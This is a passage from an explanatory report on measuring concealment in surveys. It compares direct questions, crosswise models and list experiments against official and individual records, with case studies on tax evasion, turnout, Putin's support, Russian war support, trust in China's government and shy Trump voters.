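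Among the students, speed made no difference. Much of the problem in their estimates came from the harmless questions. One asked whether the first digit of the mother's house number was between 1 and 6. Wolter and Diekmann assumed that this was true for 84.5 percent of people, based on a known regularity in how often numbers start with each digit. When they asked directly, only 72.5 percent of students and 65 percent of Swiss respondents said "yes". If the 65 percent is right, nobody has the disease in question, and everyone answers honestly and carefully, then 35 percent will report "same", and the formula will turn this into an estimate of 28 percent. With the students' figure, the estimate would be 17 percent. When recalculated with the measured frequencies, the student estimates fell and no longer differed significantly from zero. The Swiss estimates also fell but remained too high.

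### Why a higher crosswise estimate proves little

Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, point out that random ticking and greater honesty usually shift an estimate in the same direction. If a behaviour is embarrassing and rare, such as having been arrested, more honest answers raise the estimate, and random ticking raises it towards 50 percent. If a behaviour is admirable and common, such as paying taxes, both lower it. Almost all crosswise studies ask about behaviours of these kinds, so they can't show whether the method makes people more honest or just confuses them.

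The two explanations, honesty and random ticking, predict opposite results for behaviour that is admirable but rare, or embarrassing but common. More honest answers should lower the estimate for donating blood, which few people do, and raise it for crossing the road at a red light, which most people have done. Random ticking should have the opposite effect in both cases. Walzenbach and Hinz included both behaviours among five experiments in a yearly online survey of residents of Konstanz, a town in southern Germany.

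| Behaviour | Direct question | Crosswise model | External figure | Effect of more honesty | Effect of random ticking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | 80.0% | 81.3% | 46% | Lower | Lower |
| Donated blood | 11.1% | 22.0% | Below 4% | Lower | Higher |
| Jaywalked | 89.8% | 88.7% | None | Higher | Lower |

The crosswise model doubled the share of people who claimed to have donated blood to 22 percent, moving it further from the Red Cross figure. If the direct answers were right, about 28 percent of the crosswise group must have ticked at random to produce that result, or about 39 percent if the true share was 4 percent. For jaywalking and voting, the two formats gave almost the same results. For the other two behaviours, littering and keeping too much change, the crosswise model produced significantly more admissions. Both are embarrassing and fairly rare, so random ticking would explain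 the increase as well as more honest answers would.

Earlier experience with the crosswise model didn't improve the results. Among people who had seen it in an earlier year, 25 percent claimed to have donated blood, compared with 21 percent of newcomers. In one version of the jaywalking question, only 77 percent of the experienced respondents admitted it, compared with 94 percent of newcomers. Walzenbach and Hinz suspect that the strange format makes people worry about privacy when they otherwise wouldn't, though they didn't test this. They advise against using the crosswise model in surveys of the general population.

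This casts doubt on the average difference of 4.88 points that Schnell and Thomas found between crosswise and direct estimates. If the typical direct estimate in their collection is around 3 percent, as the comparison with Sagoe's meta-analysis suggested, random ticking by about one respondent in ten would produce the entire difference.

### Checks against records of each person

Official totals are a weak check. The Konstanz survey overestimated turnout by 34 points, mostly because people interested in politics were more likely to take part. If researchers have a record for each respondent, they can compare each group's answers with what its members did.

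Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, compared the two methods on voter turnout in New Zealand and London. They examined the list results separately for respondents who had voted and those who hadn't. The sensitive statement was about not voting, so the list estimate should be zero among voters and 100 percent among non-voters. Anything above zero among voters is a false positive, and any shortfall among non-voters is a false denial. Compared with the direct question, the lists did not reduce false denials, and they led to more false positives, as if some voters had said they hadn't voted. The direct question produced fewer errors overall.

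Even so, the list estimates of turnout were closer to the truth in total, because the false positives among voters offset the false denials among non-voters. A researcher without the voting records would have concluded that the lists had made people more honest. The same problem arose in the imaginary tax survey at the start, where confused taxpayers lifted the estimate to the correct figure.

Höglinger and Jann let people cheat in online games and later asked whether they had. Because the researchers knew who had cheated, they could count both false positives and false negatives. The crosswise model had a false positive rate above 10 percent, while two versions of classic randomized response didn't have this problem. When asked directly, people in some of these settings admitted to less than half of the actual cheating, according to Bursztyn and colleagues.

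Direct questions did even worse at uncovering tax evasion by Ugandan firms. Yannick Markhof and colleagues linked records from the national tax authority to those of the city of Kampala. Slides by Markhof describe linked records for more than 138,000 firms and two surveys of small and medium-sized businesses, with 1,460 in late 2023 and 1,923 a year later. In 87 percent of cases, interviewers spoke to the person who knew most about the firm's taxes. The registered plan, *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda*, was to ask half the firms in each experiment about national taxes and half about city taxes.

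In one study, of the firms that records showed were evading tax, 85 percent denied it when asked directly. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that list experiments and randomized response sometimes fail to improve accuracy, because these formats can confuse people or make the topic seem more sensitive.

The false positive rate here is the share of honest taxpayers who report evasion, not the share of everyone surveyed. Uganda has few honest taxpayers. Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent (2026), in *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation*, found that only 14 percent of the Kampala firms they could confirm as active complied with both tax authorities. If 140 of 1,000 firms are honest, a false positive rate of 10 percent adds 14 firms to the estimate, or 1.4 percentage points. If 950 are honest, the same rate adds 95 firms, or 9.5 points. False positives from the same question format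 can therefore do little harm when a trait is common but make the estimate useless when it is rare.

Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) surveyed only people with criminal convictions. Some denied having one when asked directly, but nobody in the sample could be wrongly counted as guilty. A format that made half the respondents tick "yes" at random might therefore look impressive in such a study. The validation studies of randomized response that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled have the same weakness.

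The most favourable result for list experiments comes from Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), who compared survey estimates with the official result of an anti-abortion referendum. The list estimates were closer to the result than the direct ones, though less precise. This evidence concerns a political choice rather than cheating or tax, but it relies on an official total, and the study of turnout in New Zealand and London shows that an estimate can nearly match a total because errors cancel.

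### The case for the list experiment

Defenders of the list experiment can point out that 160 of the 166 experiments Blair and colleagues could check passed the test for design effects. The test relies on the fact that adding one statement to a list can only leave a person's count unchanged or raise it by one. So the share of the treatment group who answer "two or fewer" can't be higher than the share of the control group who do, or lower than the share of the control group who answer "one or fewer".

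The Kenyan survey on vote buying illustrates this. The next table shows the limits and the results for both treatment groups, calculated from the printed counts.

| Answer | Lower limit, from the control group | "Received money" group | "Voted because of money" group | Upper limit, from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or fewer | 0% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| Two or fewer | 46.6% | 78.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% |
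| Three or fewer | 84.4% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Four or fewer | 96.0% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 100% |

All eight results lie within the limits, so the Kenyan lists show no sign of a design effect.

Careless answers can pass this test too. If people pick a number at random, 60 percent of them will answer "two or fewer" on a list of four statements and 50 percent on a list of five. The test requires the second figure to lie between 60 percent and 40 percent, the share who answer "one or fewer" on the shorter list, and it does. Random answers also satisfy the limits at every other number, because they look like the answers of a group in which half the people have the trait. Because the test allows for sampling error, even the Spanish survey passed, although it produced a negative estimate for half of the political spectrum. The 160 passes are therefore good evidence against gross distortions but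 hardly any evidence against carelessness.

Comparing questions within one survey can be more informative. In Kenya, the direct estimate for being swayed by money was 7.6 percent and the list estimate was 23.5 percent. Random answers could explain that gap only if about 37 percent of respondents had picked a number at random. The same share of random answers would have raised the estimate for receiving money from 23 percent to about 33 percent, but the list estimate was 20.4 percent, well below that even with a standard error of 5 points. Unless people were much more careless about one statement than the other, something else must explain the gap for being swayed by money, and concealment is the most obvious explanation.

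Researchers can also build checks into new surveys. A question about something that nobody has experienced measures false positives directly, and one about an embarrassing but common behaviour shows whether a higher estimate is due to honesty or to random answers. *When to Protect?* (Gingerich, Oliveros and colleagues, 2016) combines crosswise and direct answers from the same survey in a model that tests whether people need the protection of the crosswise format. This test helps only if respondents follow the crosswise instructions.

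Newer formats may make the task easier. Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, used what they call a ballot-bag survey in Egypt to ask about irregular migration. Its estimates were close to those of a list experiment and much more precise, while the direct question appeared to be biased. The ballot-bag survey and the list experiment could share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with individual records would be.

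### Which way the errors push the averages

Confusion inflates the apparent bias for the traits that researchers usually study, because it raises indirect estimates of rare, embarrassing traits and lowers those of common, admirable ones. Confusion alone could explain the average gap for underreported traits, which is about −4 points. If the typical trait applies to 10 percent of people, about one respondent in ten picking numbers at random would produce the whole gap.

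Confusion can't plausibly explain the average of +14 points for support for authoritarian regimes. If 85 percent of people truly support a leader, 40 percent of respondents would have to answer at random to lower the list estimate by 14 points. So that average is much better evidence of concealment than the smaller one.

Distrust has the opposite effect and makes the bias look smaller than it is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 citizens oppose their government, and 100 of them deny it when asked directly. The true bias is −10 points. If 50 of those 100 also leave their opposition out of their count in a list experiment, the list estimate will be 15 percent instead of 20, and the gap between the direct and list estimates will be only −5 points. Self-deception, as with the heavy drinker described earlier, and deliberately lowered counts also shrink the gap.

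Which error is larger probably depends on the stakes. In an anonymous web survey about a minor embarrassment, few people have a reason to distrust the list and many click through it quickly, so the measured gap is more likely to be too large. When people could lose their job or freedom by answering honestly, they have good reason to be cautious even with a list, and the gap is more likely to be too small. The crosswise averages should be discounted most, since they come mostly from rare and embarrassing behaviours, for which random ticking always exaggerates the bias.

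## Percentage points and the share of people who conceal

Even a perfectly accurate gap in percentage points doesn't show how likely a person with an embarrassing trait is to deny it. That likelihood is the concealment rate, the share of people with a trait who say they don't have it when asked directly. Blair and colleagues give the link between the two measures in a footnote. If nobody falsely claims the trait, the bias is

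δ = −π* × c

where π* is the true share of people with the trait and c is the concealment rate. Suppose that 10 percent of people hold an unpopular view and half of them deny it. A direct question finds 5 percent, so the bias is −5 points. If 60 percent hold the view and half deny it, the direct question finds 30 percent and the bias is −30 points. People are equally secretive in both cases, but the bias is six times as large in the second.

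For traits that people overreport, the bias is the share who lack the trait multiplied by the proportion of them who claim it. If 80 percent of people voted and a quarter of nonvoters say they did, the bias is +5 percentage points.

Only people who have a trait can conceal it, so underreporting can't bias a survey by more than the share of people who have the trait. In the list experiments, the average bias for underreported traits is −3.5 percentage points. If 60 percent of people have a trait, a bias of that size means that about 6 percent of those who have it conceal it. If 5 percent have it, 70 percent of them conceal it.

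### From a gap back to a concealment rate

Researchers can reverse the calculation by treating the indirect estimate as the true share:

concealment rate = 1 − (direct estimate / indirect estimate)

For Kenyans who voted for a party because of money, the concealment rate is 1 − 7.6/23.5, or 68 percent. For Sri Lankans who had been sexually assaulted, it is 1 − 1.4/13.4, or 90 percent. The Kenyan gap is larger in percentage points (−15.9 against −12.0), but a larger proportion of the Sri Lankan victims seem to have kept silent.

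The formula can also give impossible answers. More Kenyans reported receiving money when asked directly than the list estimate implied, so the concealment rate for that question is −13 percent. Sampling error can easily produce a negative rate, and so can people falsely claiming to have received money.

Rare traits make the estimate very noisy, because the formula divides by a small and uncertain number. The next table shows this for a survey of 2,000 people in which exactly half of those with the trait deny it. It uses the earlier variance formula for list experiments and ignores the much smaller error in the direct estimate. Negative concealment rates appear as zero.

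| True share | Direct estimate | 95% range of the list estimate | Concealment rates within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | −3% to 13% | 0% to 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% to 18% | 0% to 72% |
| 20% | 10% | 12% to 28% | 17% to 64% |
| 60% | 30% | 52% to 68% | 42% to 56% |

For a view that 60 percent of people hold, the survey shows that about half of them hide it. For a view that 10 percent hold, the same survey's results are consistent with anything from none of them hiding it to almost three quarters hiding it. Estimating that share as precisely as for the 60 percent view would take about 70,000 respondents.

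A larger sample doesn't remove the error from careless answers. Suppose 2 percent of people have a trait and all of them admit it when asked directly, but a tenth of respondents pick a number at random in the list experiment. The list estimate will be 6.8 percent, and the formula will give a concealment rate of 71 percent although the true rate is zero.

### What records show about direct answers

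Researchers who have a record of what each respondent did can count false denials without an indirect estimate. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that had such records, excluding those with only an official total. They found ten that compared a direct question with at least one other format, and added nine that used only direct questions. They present the studies side by side and don't calculate an average.

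Eleven of the comparisons in the collection give both the share of people with the trait who deny it and the share of people without it who claim it. The next table shows seven of them, with voting recoded as not voting so that the embarrassing answer is always the one counted. The gaps are calculated from the rounded shares.

| Behaviour | True share | Share who reported it | Gap | People with the trait who denied it | People without the trait who claimed it |
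|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in an online prediction game | 24% | 2% | −22 points | 90% | 0% |
| Smoking (female soldiers) | 26% | 19% | −7 points | 33% | 2% |
| Cheating in an online dice game | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 29% | 1% |
| Not voting, New Zealand 2017 | 6% | 4% | −2 points | 29% | 0% |
| Not voting, UK 2017 | 13% | 10% | −3 points | 27% | 2% |
| Not voting, Norway 1969–2021 | 14% | 11% | −3 points | 26% | 1% |
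| Smoking during pregnancy | 15% | 13% | −2 points | 18% | 1% |

In every row, people with something to hide were far more likely to give a false answer than people with nothing to hide. The same was true of the Ugandan firms, where 85 percent of tax evaders denied it and 5 percent of firms that hadn't evaded tax said they had. The asymmetry also appears for things people are proud of. Among people without a higher education qualification, 12 percent claimed one, while 4 percent of those who had one didn't report it. Among people without a Covid vaccination, 8 percent said they had been vaccinated, while 2 percent of vaccinated people said they hadn't. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the difference for undesirable behaviours as "several orders of magnitude", which is too strong, because the larger rate for those behaviours is about 16 to 29 times the smaller one where the smaller one isn't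 zero.

The 90 percent in the first row is less certain than the others. Researchers knew the total amount of cheating in the prediction game but not who had cheated, so Bursztyn and colleagues had to make an additional assumption to include it.

A survey estimate can be only slightly off even when there is a good deal of concealment. In the study of smoking during pregnancy, researchers compared the answers of 2,997 Norwegian women with their blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Out of every 1,000 women, about 150 smoked and 27 of those denied it, while 8 or 9 non-smokers counted as admitting it. The survey estimate was therefore only about 2 points too low, even though nearly one smoker in five gave a false answer. In the dice game, about 4 of some 15 cheaters denied cheating and about 4 honest players seemed to admit it, so the two errors cancelled out.

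### Why 96 percent agreement isn't proof of honesty

The Norwegian election surveys are among the most accurate in the collection. Statistics Norway has linked its election survey to official records since 1969 (Kleven 2022, *The effect of nonresponse and measurement errors on turnout estimates*). For decades, it sent the names in the sample to local election committees, which looked up whether each person had voted. In each survey, between 92 and 99 percent of the answers matched the records, averaging 96 percent across surveys.

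Agreement was well below that average among the non-voters. Of every 1,000 respondents, about 860 had voted and had no reason to lie, and nearly all of them answered correctly. Of the roughly 140 who hadn't voted, 36 claimed that they had. Even if every non-voter had lied, the answers would still have matched the records 86 percent of the time, so the agreement rate mostly reflects how many people voted.

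Kleven also found that young people with little education overreported voting considerably more than others did. This group was also the least likely to take part, and nonresponse distorted the turnout figures more than false answers did. Turnout in the surveys was between 6 and 15 points above the official figure, but false answers from those who took part account for only about 3 points on average.

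Small differences between survey modes look larger after the same conversion. The Norwegian experiment described earlier found 4.2 percent overreporting by phone and 2.8 percent on the web. If these are shares of all respondents, and a fifth of respondents hadn't voted, then 21 percent of non-voters told an interviewer they had voted and 14 percent said so on the web form.

### Reported and true prevalence in six domains

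Bursztyn and colleagues compare topics with a third measure, the reported prevalence divided by the true prevalence. A ratio of 0.5 means that the survey figure is half the figure in the records, and a ratio above 1 means that people overreport. The ratios in the next table are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Domain | Embarrassing traits | Admirable traits |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.19 (benefit fraud, asked on a computer) to 0.58 (earlier conviction) | None |
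| Economic outcomes | 0.71 (bankruptcy) to 0.89 (applying for unemployment insurance) | None |
| Education | 0.97 (having failed a class) | 1.16 (completing higher education) |
| Health | 0.73 (smoking, female soldiers) to 0.87 (smoking during pregnancy) | 1.03 (Covid vaccination) to 2.1 (minutes of physical activity) |
| Moral behaviour | 0.08 (cheating in the prediction game) to about 1 (cheating in the dice game) | 1.7 (median donation to charity) to 2.0 (returning money received by mistake) |
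| Voting | 0.67 (not voting, New Zealand) to 0.79 (not voting, Norway) | Not listed |

The ratio depends heavily on which answer the researcher counts. Among Norwegian respondents, 89 percent said they had voted and 86 percent had, a ratio of 1.03. The same answers give a ratio of 0.79 for non-voting, because 11 percent said they had not voted and 14 percent had not. Bursztyn and colleagues count non-voters for turnout but vaccinated people for vaccination, which makes turnout reports look much less accurate than vaccination reports. If they had counted the unvaccinated, the vaccination ratio would have been 0.94.

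Some of the highest ratios may have little to do with lying. Canadian adults reported 49 minutes of physical activity while a motion sensor recorded 23, but few people know how many minutes they are active. The study of returned money seems to have asked people what they would do, and 65 percent said they would send it back, but only 32 percent did. Some of those who said they would but didn't may have sincerely misjudged themselves.

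The lowest ratios for crime come from a Dutch study of benefit fraud. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (2000), in *A Comparison of Randomized Response, Computer-Assisted Self-Interview, and Face-to-Face Direct Questioning*, interviewed only people whom the authorities had identified as having committed fraud, though the interviewers didn't know this. At least three quarters denied the fraud, but the groups were small (99 people face to face and 47 on a computer), so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Whether someone was still receiving a benefit was one of the factors related to admitting fraud.

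Since everyone in that study had committed fraud, the true share was 100 percent and the gap was the same size as the concealment rate, about −75 points. In a survey of the general population where 2 percent had committed benefit fraud, the same concealment rate would produce a gap of −1.5 points.

### Why researchers call the bias both severe and small

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that social desirability bias is "severely distorting self-reported responses", while Blair and colleagues find that it is typically smaller than 10 percentage points. Much of this disagreement comes from the different measures. Six of the seven gaps in the table of false answers are smaller than 10 points, which fits Blair and colleagues' conclusion. In the same six rows, 18 to 33 percent of the people with something to hide gave a false answer, which fits the word "severe" much better.

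Blair and colleagues mention a meta-analysis in which 30 to 70 percent of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. If 5 percent of a population use drugs, denial at those rates lowers the survey estimate by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, which is no larger than the average for underreporting in the studies Blair and colleagues collected.

The topics also differ. Many of the studies with records are about fraud, convictions and cheating, where an honest answer could lead to punishment or disgrace. The list experiments include far more questions about politics and prejudice, on which many respondents may have had little to hide. Four of the 19 studies with records surveyed only people known to have the trait, which makes the gap as large as it can be for a given concealment rate. Researchers may also be more likely to link records when they already suspect that people lie,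 so the collection can't show how common severe misreporting is across surveys in general.

The benchmarks also differ. Comparing answers with records counts honest mistakes as well as deliberate misreports, so it tends to overstate sensitivity bias. List experiments miss whatever people hide both in the list and when asked directly, so they can understate it.

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that random mistakes can't explain the errors in the studies they collected, because random mistakes wouldn't so consistently make people look better. This is a good argument against pure carelessness, but honest errors can also lean in one direction, as with the regular voters who remember an earlier election. People also forget things they did more easily than they remember things they didn't do. Records alone can't settle the matter, since they show that an answer is false but not why the respondent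 gave it.

Record checks and list experiments overlap most on turnout, and their results there don't conflict. In the three sets of election surveys with records, respondents overreported turnout by 2 or 3 percentage points. The list experiments' average of +7 is higher, but its credible interval includes those values.

A more basic limit of the evidence from records is that records hardly ever exist for opinions. Every trait in the 19 studies is something people did or something that happened to them, such as a bankruptcy, a vaccination or a vote. Bursztyn and colleagues list sexual behaviour, racial or xenophobic attitudes, and corruption as subjects where there is evidence of the bias but there are no individual records. Even a secret ballot, which comes close to recording political opinions, shows only vote totals.

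It is hard to know whether concealment rates for behaviour are a good guide to those for opinions. Someone who has committed benefit fraud may lose money or face prosecution, while someone with an unpopular opinion in a democracy usually risks only disapproval, which suggests that people hide opinions less. But denying an opinion is safer than denying a crime, because nobody can check the denial against a register.

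## Hidden political dissent, in surveys and in public

No official record can disprove someone's denial that they hold an opinion, but in some countries expressing the wrong opinion can still lead to a fine or prison. Blair and colleagues found the largest average bias, +14 points, in support for authoritarian governments. Some newer studies in Russia and China found larger gaps, but some of the Russian studies also give strong reason to doubt that concealment explains all of the gap.

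### Putin's popularity

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin’s Popularity Real?*, placed list experiments in two nationally representative surveys of about 1,600 people each, run by the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation. The control group saw a list of three politicians and circled a number on a card to say how many they generally supported. The treatment group did the same with Vladimir Putin added to the list. One version of the list used party leaders of the day, and the other used Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin.

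In January 2015, respondents shown a list of three party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92 of the four. The difference puts Putin's support at 81 percent, compared with 86 percent when interviewers asked directly. Across the four experiments in January and March, direct questions gave estimates 5 to 9 points higher than the lists did. The journal version by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) gives the same overall result, with support of about 80 percent.

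A list of unpopular politicians protects respondents poorly, because anyone who answers "none" on the list that includes Putin reveals that they don't support him. In January, 37 percent of the people who saw him listed with the party leaders said they supported exactly one. If all of them supported nobody and answered "one" out of fear, his true support would be 44 percent. Frye and colleagues find this implausible, since it requires that nobody who saw that list supported only Putin.

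Frye and colleagues also tested for what they call artificial deflation. People may undercount as a list gets longer, whatever the added item is, which would make support look lower than it is. The March survey therefore included a placebo list experiment about Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no reason to be afraid of discussing. Castro had 60 percent support in the direct question and 51 percent in the list, a 9-point gap that was about the same as Putin's. A second placebo, on whether respondents were over 55, showed no gap. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's support was genuine.

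Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022, as the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and then the invasion of Ukraine made the risks of dissent more obvious. The gaps for Putin were now between +9 and +29 points. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), they write that they might have made strong and possibly wrong claims about concealment if they hadn't run more placebos. The next table shows the surveys in which they could compare Putin with somebody else. Grudinin was a Communist presidential candidate, and the last column gives the list estimate divided by the direct one.

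| Survey | Person | Direct estimate | List estimate | Gap | List as a share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Putin (two lists) | 63% | 40% and 44% | +23 and +19 | 63% and 70% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | +22 | 61% |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 | 105% |
| June 2021 | Putin (two lists) | 69% | 46% and 48% | +23 and +21 | 67% and 70% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | +22 | 64% |
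| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | +12 | 60% |
| June 2022 | Putin, list of leaders | 84% | 63% | +21 | 75% |
| June 2022 | Castro, list of leaders | 54% | 40% | +14 | 74% |
| June 2022 | Putin, list of statements | 84% | 55% | +29 | 65% |
| June 2022 | Castro, list of statements | 54% | 23% | +31 | 43% |

Frye and colleagues consider it more plausible that list experiments undercount support and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, although they can't rule out some concealment. If concealment explained the gaps between his support in direct questions and in list experiments, Russians must have been about as afraid to withhold support from a dead Soviet leader and a Cuban leader as from their own president. They must also have felt free to speak about Navalny just after his arrest.

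The last column suggests a possible simple explanation for the undercount. If a third of respondents give the same number however long the list is, every list estimate falls by a third, which roughly matches all the 2021 figures except Navalny's. On that assumption, his true support was about 35 percent in March 2021 and people did hide it, though the sampling error is large. This doesn't fully explain Castro's result, since his estimated support fell by more than half on the list of statements.

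This also weakens the +14 average as evidence of concealment. Random answers probably would not produce such a large gap, but if 85 percent of people truly support a leader, a gap of that size would appear if only one respondent in six gave the same number regardless of the list's length. The average includes the four experiments from 2015, and Castro's gap in the same year was as large as theirs.

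The undercount matters less when measuring changes over time. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points both in the direct question and on the list of historical leaders. Unless the error changed in the meantime, his actual popularity increased after the invasion.

### Russian support for the war in Ukraine

*Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war* (Chapkovski and Zakharov, 2022) reports that the Russian state has threatened opponents of the war with enormous fines and up to 15 years in prison. On 4 April 2022, about six weeks after the invasion, Chapkovski and Schaub ran a list experiment with 3,000 Russians recruited on Toloka, a website where people do small online jobs for money (*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, 2022). The control list asked about monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage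 and state measures to prevent abortion. The treatment list added "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine".

The list estimate of support was 53 percent, while 68 percent of the control group said "yes" when asked directly afterwards. If the list estimate is right, about a third of the people who didn't support the war claimed that they did. Chapkovski and Schaub also split the sample by willingness to take risks. Among the more cautious half, support was 66 percent on the direct question and 46 percent on the list. Among the less cautious half, the two formats gave similar results.

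A second sample produced a smaller gap. The journal article *Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports 71 percent support for the war when people were asked directly and 61 percent in the list experiment. Concealment was greatest among people who got their news mainly from television. Of these, 87 percent said directly that they supported the war, but their list estimate was similar to everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub take this as a sign that some people were conforming to what they thought was the proper opinion, not only avoiding punishment.

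Gaps of 10 to 15 points are no larger than the gaps for Castro in the Levada surveys, so part of them may be deflation. Deflation is a harder way to explain the contrast between cautious and adventurous people, unless cautious people also undercount long lists. It may also work differently online. Frye and colleagues mention a similar online experiment by Buckley and others that seemed to inflate Putin's support. Chapkovski and Schaub also acknowledge that true support could be lower than their estimate, because careful respondents may hide their views even in a list. Their samples were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians as a whole.

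Asked directly in May 2026, 81 percent of Russians supported ending the war "as early as tomorrow" and 9 percent wanted to fight until complete victory, according to a Ukrainian think tank's survey described in Meduza's *81% of Russians support ending the war 'as early as tomorrow'* (2026). Support for ending the war had been between 72 and 75 percent since 2023. The survey shows that many Russians will tell a pollster the war should end, but it doesn't measure hidden dissent. It also doesn't contradict the list experiments, since people can support their army and still want the war to end.

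### Trust in the Chinese government

In China, estimates of the bias range from 4 to 28 percentage points. The lowest comes from Wenfang Tang's list experiment in a nationally representative face-to-face survey of 2012–13, which found that 88 percent trusted the central government, compared with 92 percent when asked directly. Two later online studies found gaps of 25 and 28 points, though an early version of one of them, Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), gives a range of 16 to 22.

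For *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in spring 2018, just after China removed its presidential term limit. They asked control respondents how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. One treatment group's list also included the central government, and another's included the local government. A separate list experiment covered the term limit.

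| Question | Direct estimate | List estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | +5.3 |
| Trusts central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | +13.7 |
| Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | +22.6 |

The gap grows with the political sensitivity of the question, as expected if people are hiding their views. An undercount that affects every list equally wouldn't produce this pattern. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gaps for the two levels of government differ by only about 8 points, and the standard error of each is probably more than 5 points. The term-limit question is also harder to compare with the others, because it used different harmless statements and its direct estimate leaves out everyone who chose "neither support nor oppose".

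Fear doesn't seem to be the only motive for overreporting. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overreported trust in the central government more than others did, but they didn't overreport support for removing the term limit any more than others. Nicholson and Huang infer that trusting the central government is partly a social norm. People with high incomes, who may have more to lose, overreported trust in both levels of government, while people with low incomes didn't.

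Even so, an estimated three quarters of respondents in the list experiment trusted the central government. Neither the Russian nor the Chinese studies show a population secretly united against its government.

### The "shy" Trump voters of 2016

Donald Trump's victory in 2016 surprised forecasters. In Wisconsin, the final forecast had Hillary Clinton ahead by more than 5 points, but she lost by less than 1. One popular explanation was that some Trump supporters had been ashamed to tell pollsters they supported him. *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?* (Coppock 2017) used the list experiment described earlier, in an online Reuters/Ipsos poll two months before the vote. The harmless items were votes to raise the minimum wage, repeal Obamacare and ban assault weapons. Few people would support all three or none, so most respondents could include Trump in their count without revealing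 that they supported him.

The list estimate of support for Trump was slightly lower than the direct estimate. Any shy Trump supporters had to be among the 67.5 percent of people who hadn't named him when asked directly. The list estimate of his support in that group was 3.3 percent, which isn't significantly different from zero. Coppock also compared the two formats across 24 subgroups, such as independents and college graduates. The difference was clearly significant only among Hispanics, and there too the direct estimate was higher.

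His list also seems to undercount Trump supporters. Among people who openly said they would vote for Trump, the list estimate should have been 100 percent, but it was 85.7 percent. If the list missed the same proportion of all Trump supporters, the corrected estimate would be about 34.5 percent, 2 points above the direct estimate. That would be a small hidden vote, well within the sampling error. Coppock's method of combining the two formats gives 34.8 percent, but it relies on assumptions that are doubtful given the 85.7 percent result.

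Coppock's survey had no interviewer, so it can't show whether people were shyer on the phone, but he points out that online polls didn't predict a Trump victory any more than phone polls did. Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016* leaves open the possibility of hidden supporters, because more than 20 percent of respondents in two surveys that October named neither Clinton nor Trump. Reviews by the American polling profession found little evidence of hidden supporters in 2016 or in 2020, when polls again underestimated Trump. *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys* describes another explanation, that Trump supporters were less likely to answer polls at all, which the 2020 review thought plausible but couldn't test.

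### What people tell a survey and what they say in public

Most Americans had little to fear from giving their opinion of Trump in an anonymous web survey, but some may still have kept quiet about him at work or at a family dinner. A person's true view can differ from their answer in an anonymous survey, and that answer can differ from what they say when others can identify them. The list experiments in the meta-analyses measure the first difference, while most claims about "hidden" opinion, including the idea that people are afraid to speak up, concern the second.

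Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents oppose a new factory. In an anonymous survey, 580 of them say so, but at a public meeting with the factory's owner only 150 do, and the other opponents keep silent or say they are in favour. The survey underestimates opposition by 2 percentage points, which is a small sensitivity bias. The opposition voiced at the meeting is another 43 points lower. A list experiment could detect only the survey's 2-point bias.

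The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for concealing one's views in public. *In Search of Self-Censorship* describes this as citizens voicing support for their government in public while despising it in private. Researchers such as Frye and colleagues and Chapkovski and Schaub also use the term for the gap between answers to direct questions and list experiments. But Kuran's claim is about what people reveal to one another, so a survey gap near zero is not evidence against it.

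A resident can be honest in an anonymous survey and dishonest at the meeting an hour later, because the survey removes some of the four conditions for misreporting that apply in public. At the meeting, the factory's owner can see who speaks, has made his preference clear and may be a customer or employer of the people in the room. A resident who trusts the survey's promise of anonymity doesn't have to worry about him when filling out the form.

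Public silence can also sustain itself, because people judge what others think by what those others say. Suppose ten neighbours all dislike their government. The first will protest if one other person is already protesting, the second if two are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. Nobody protests, because each is waiting for someone else. If a stranger from another town starts to protest, the first neighbour joins, then the second, and eventually all ten are protesting. An honest anonymous survey would have found that all ten opposed the government both before and after, while the number opposing it publicly rose from none to ten. In some accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall that Blair and colleagues cite, small protests in Leipzig had a similar effect by revealing to East Germans how many others also disliked the regime.

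Public statements can change private views too. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) found in *Endogenous Popularity* that Russians who saw lower figures for Putin's support then reported less support themselves, and a list experiment suggested that the drop was sincere. Some of the sincere support that surveys record may therefore depend on people's belief that others support him too.

### Experiments that change who is watching

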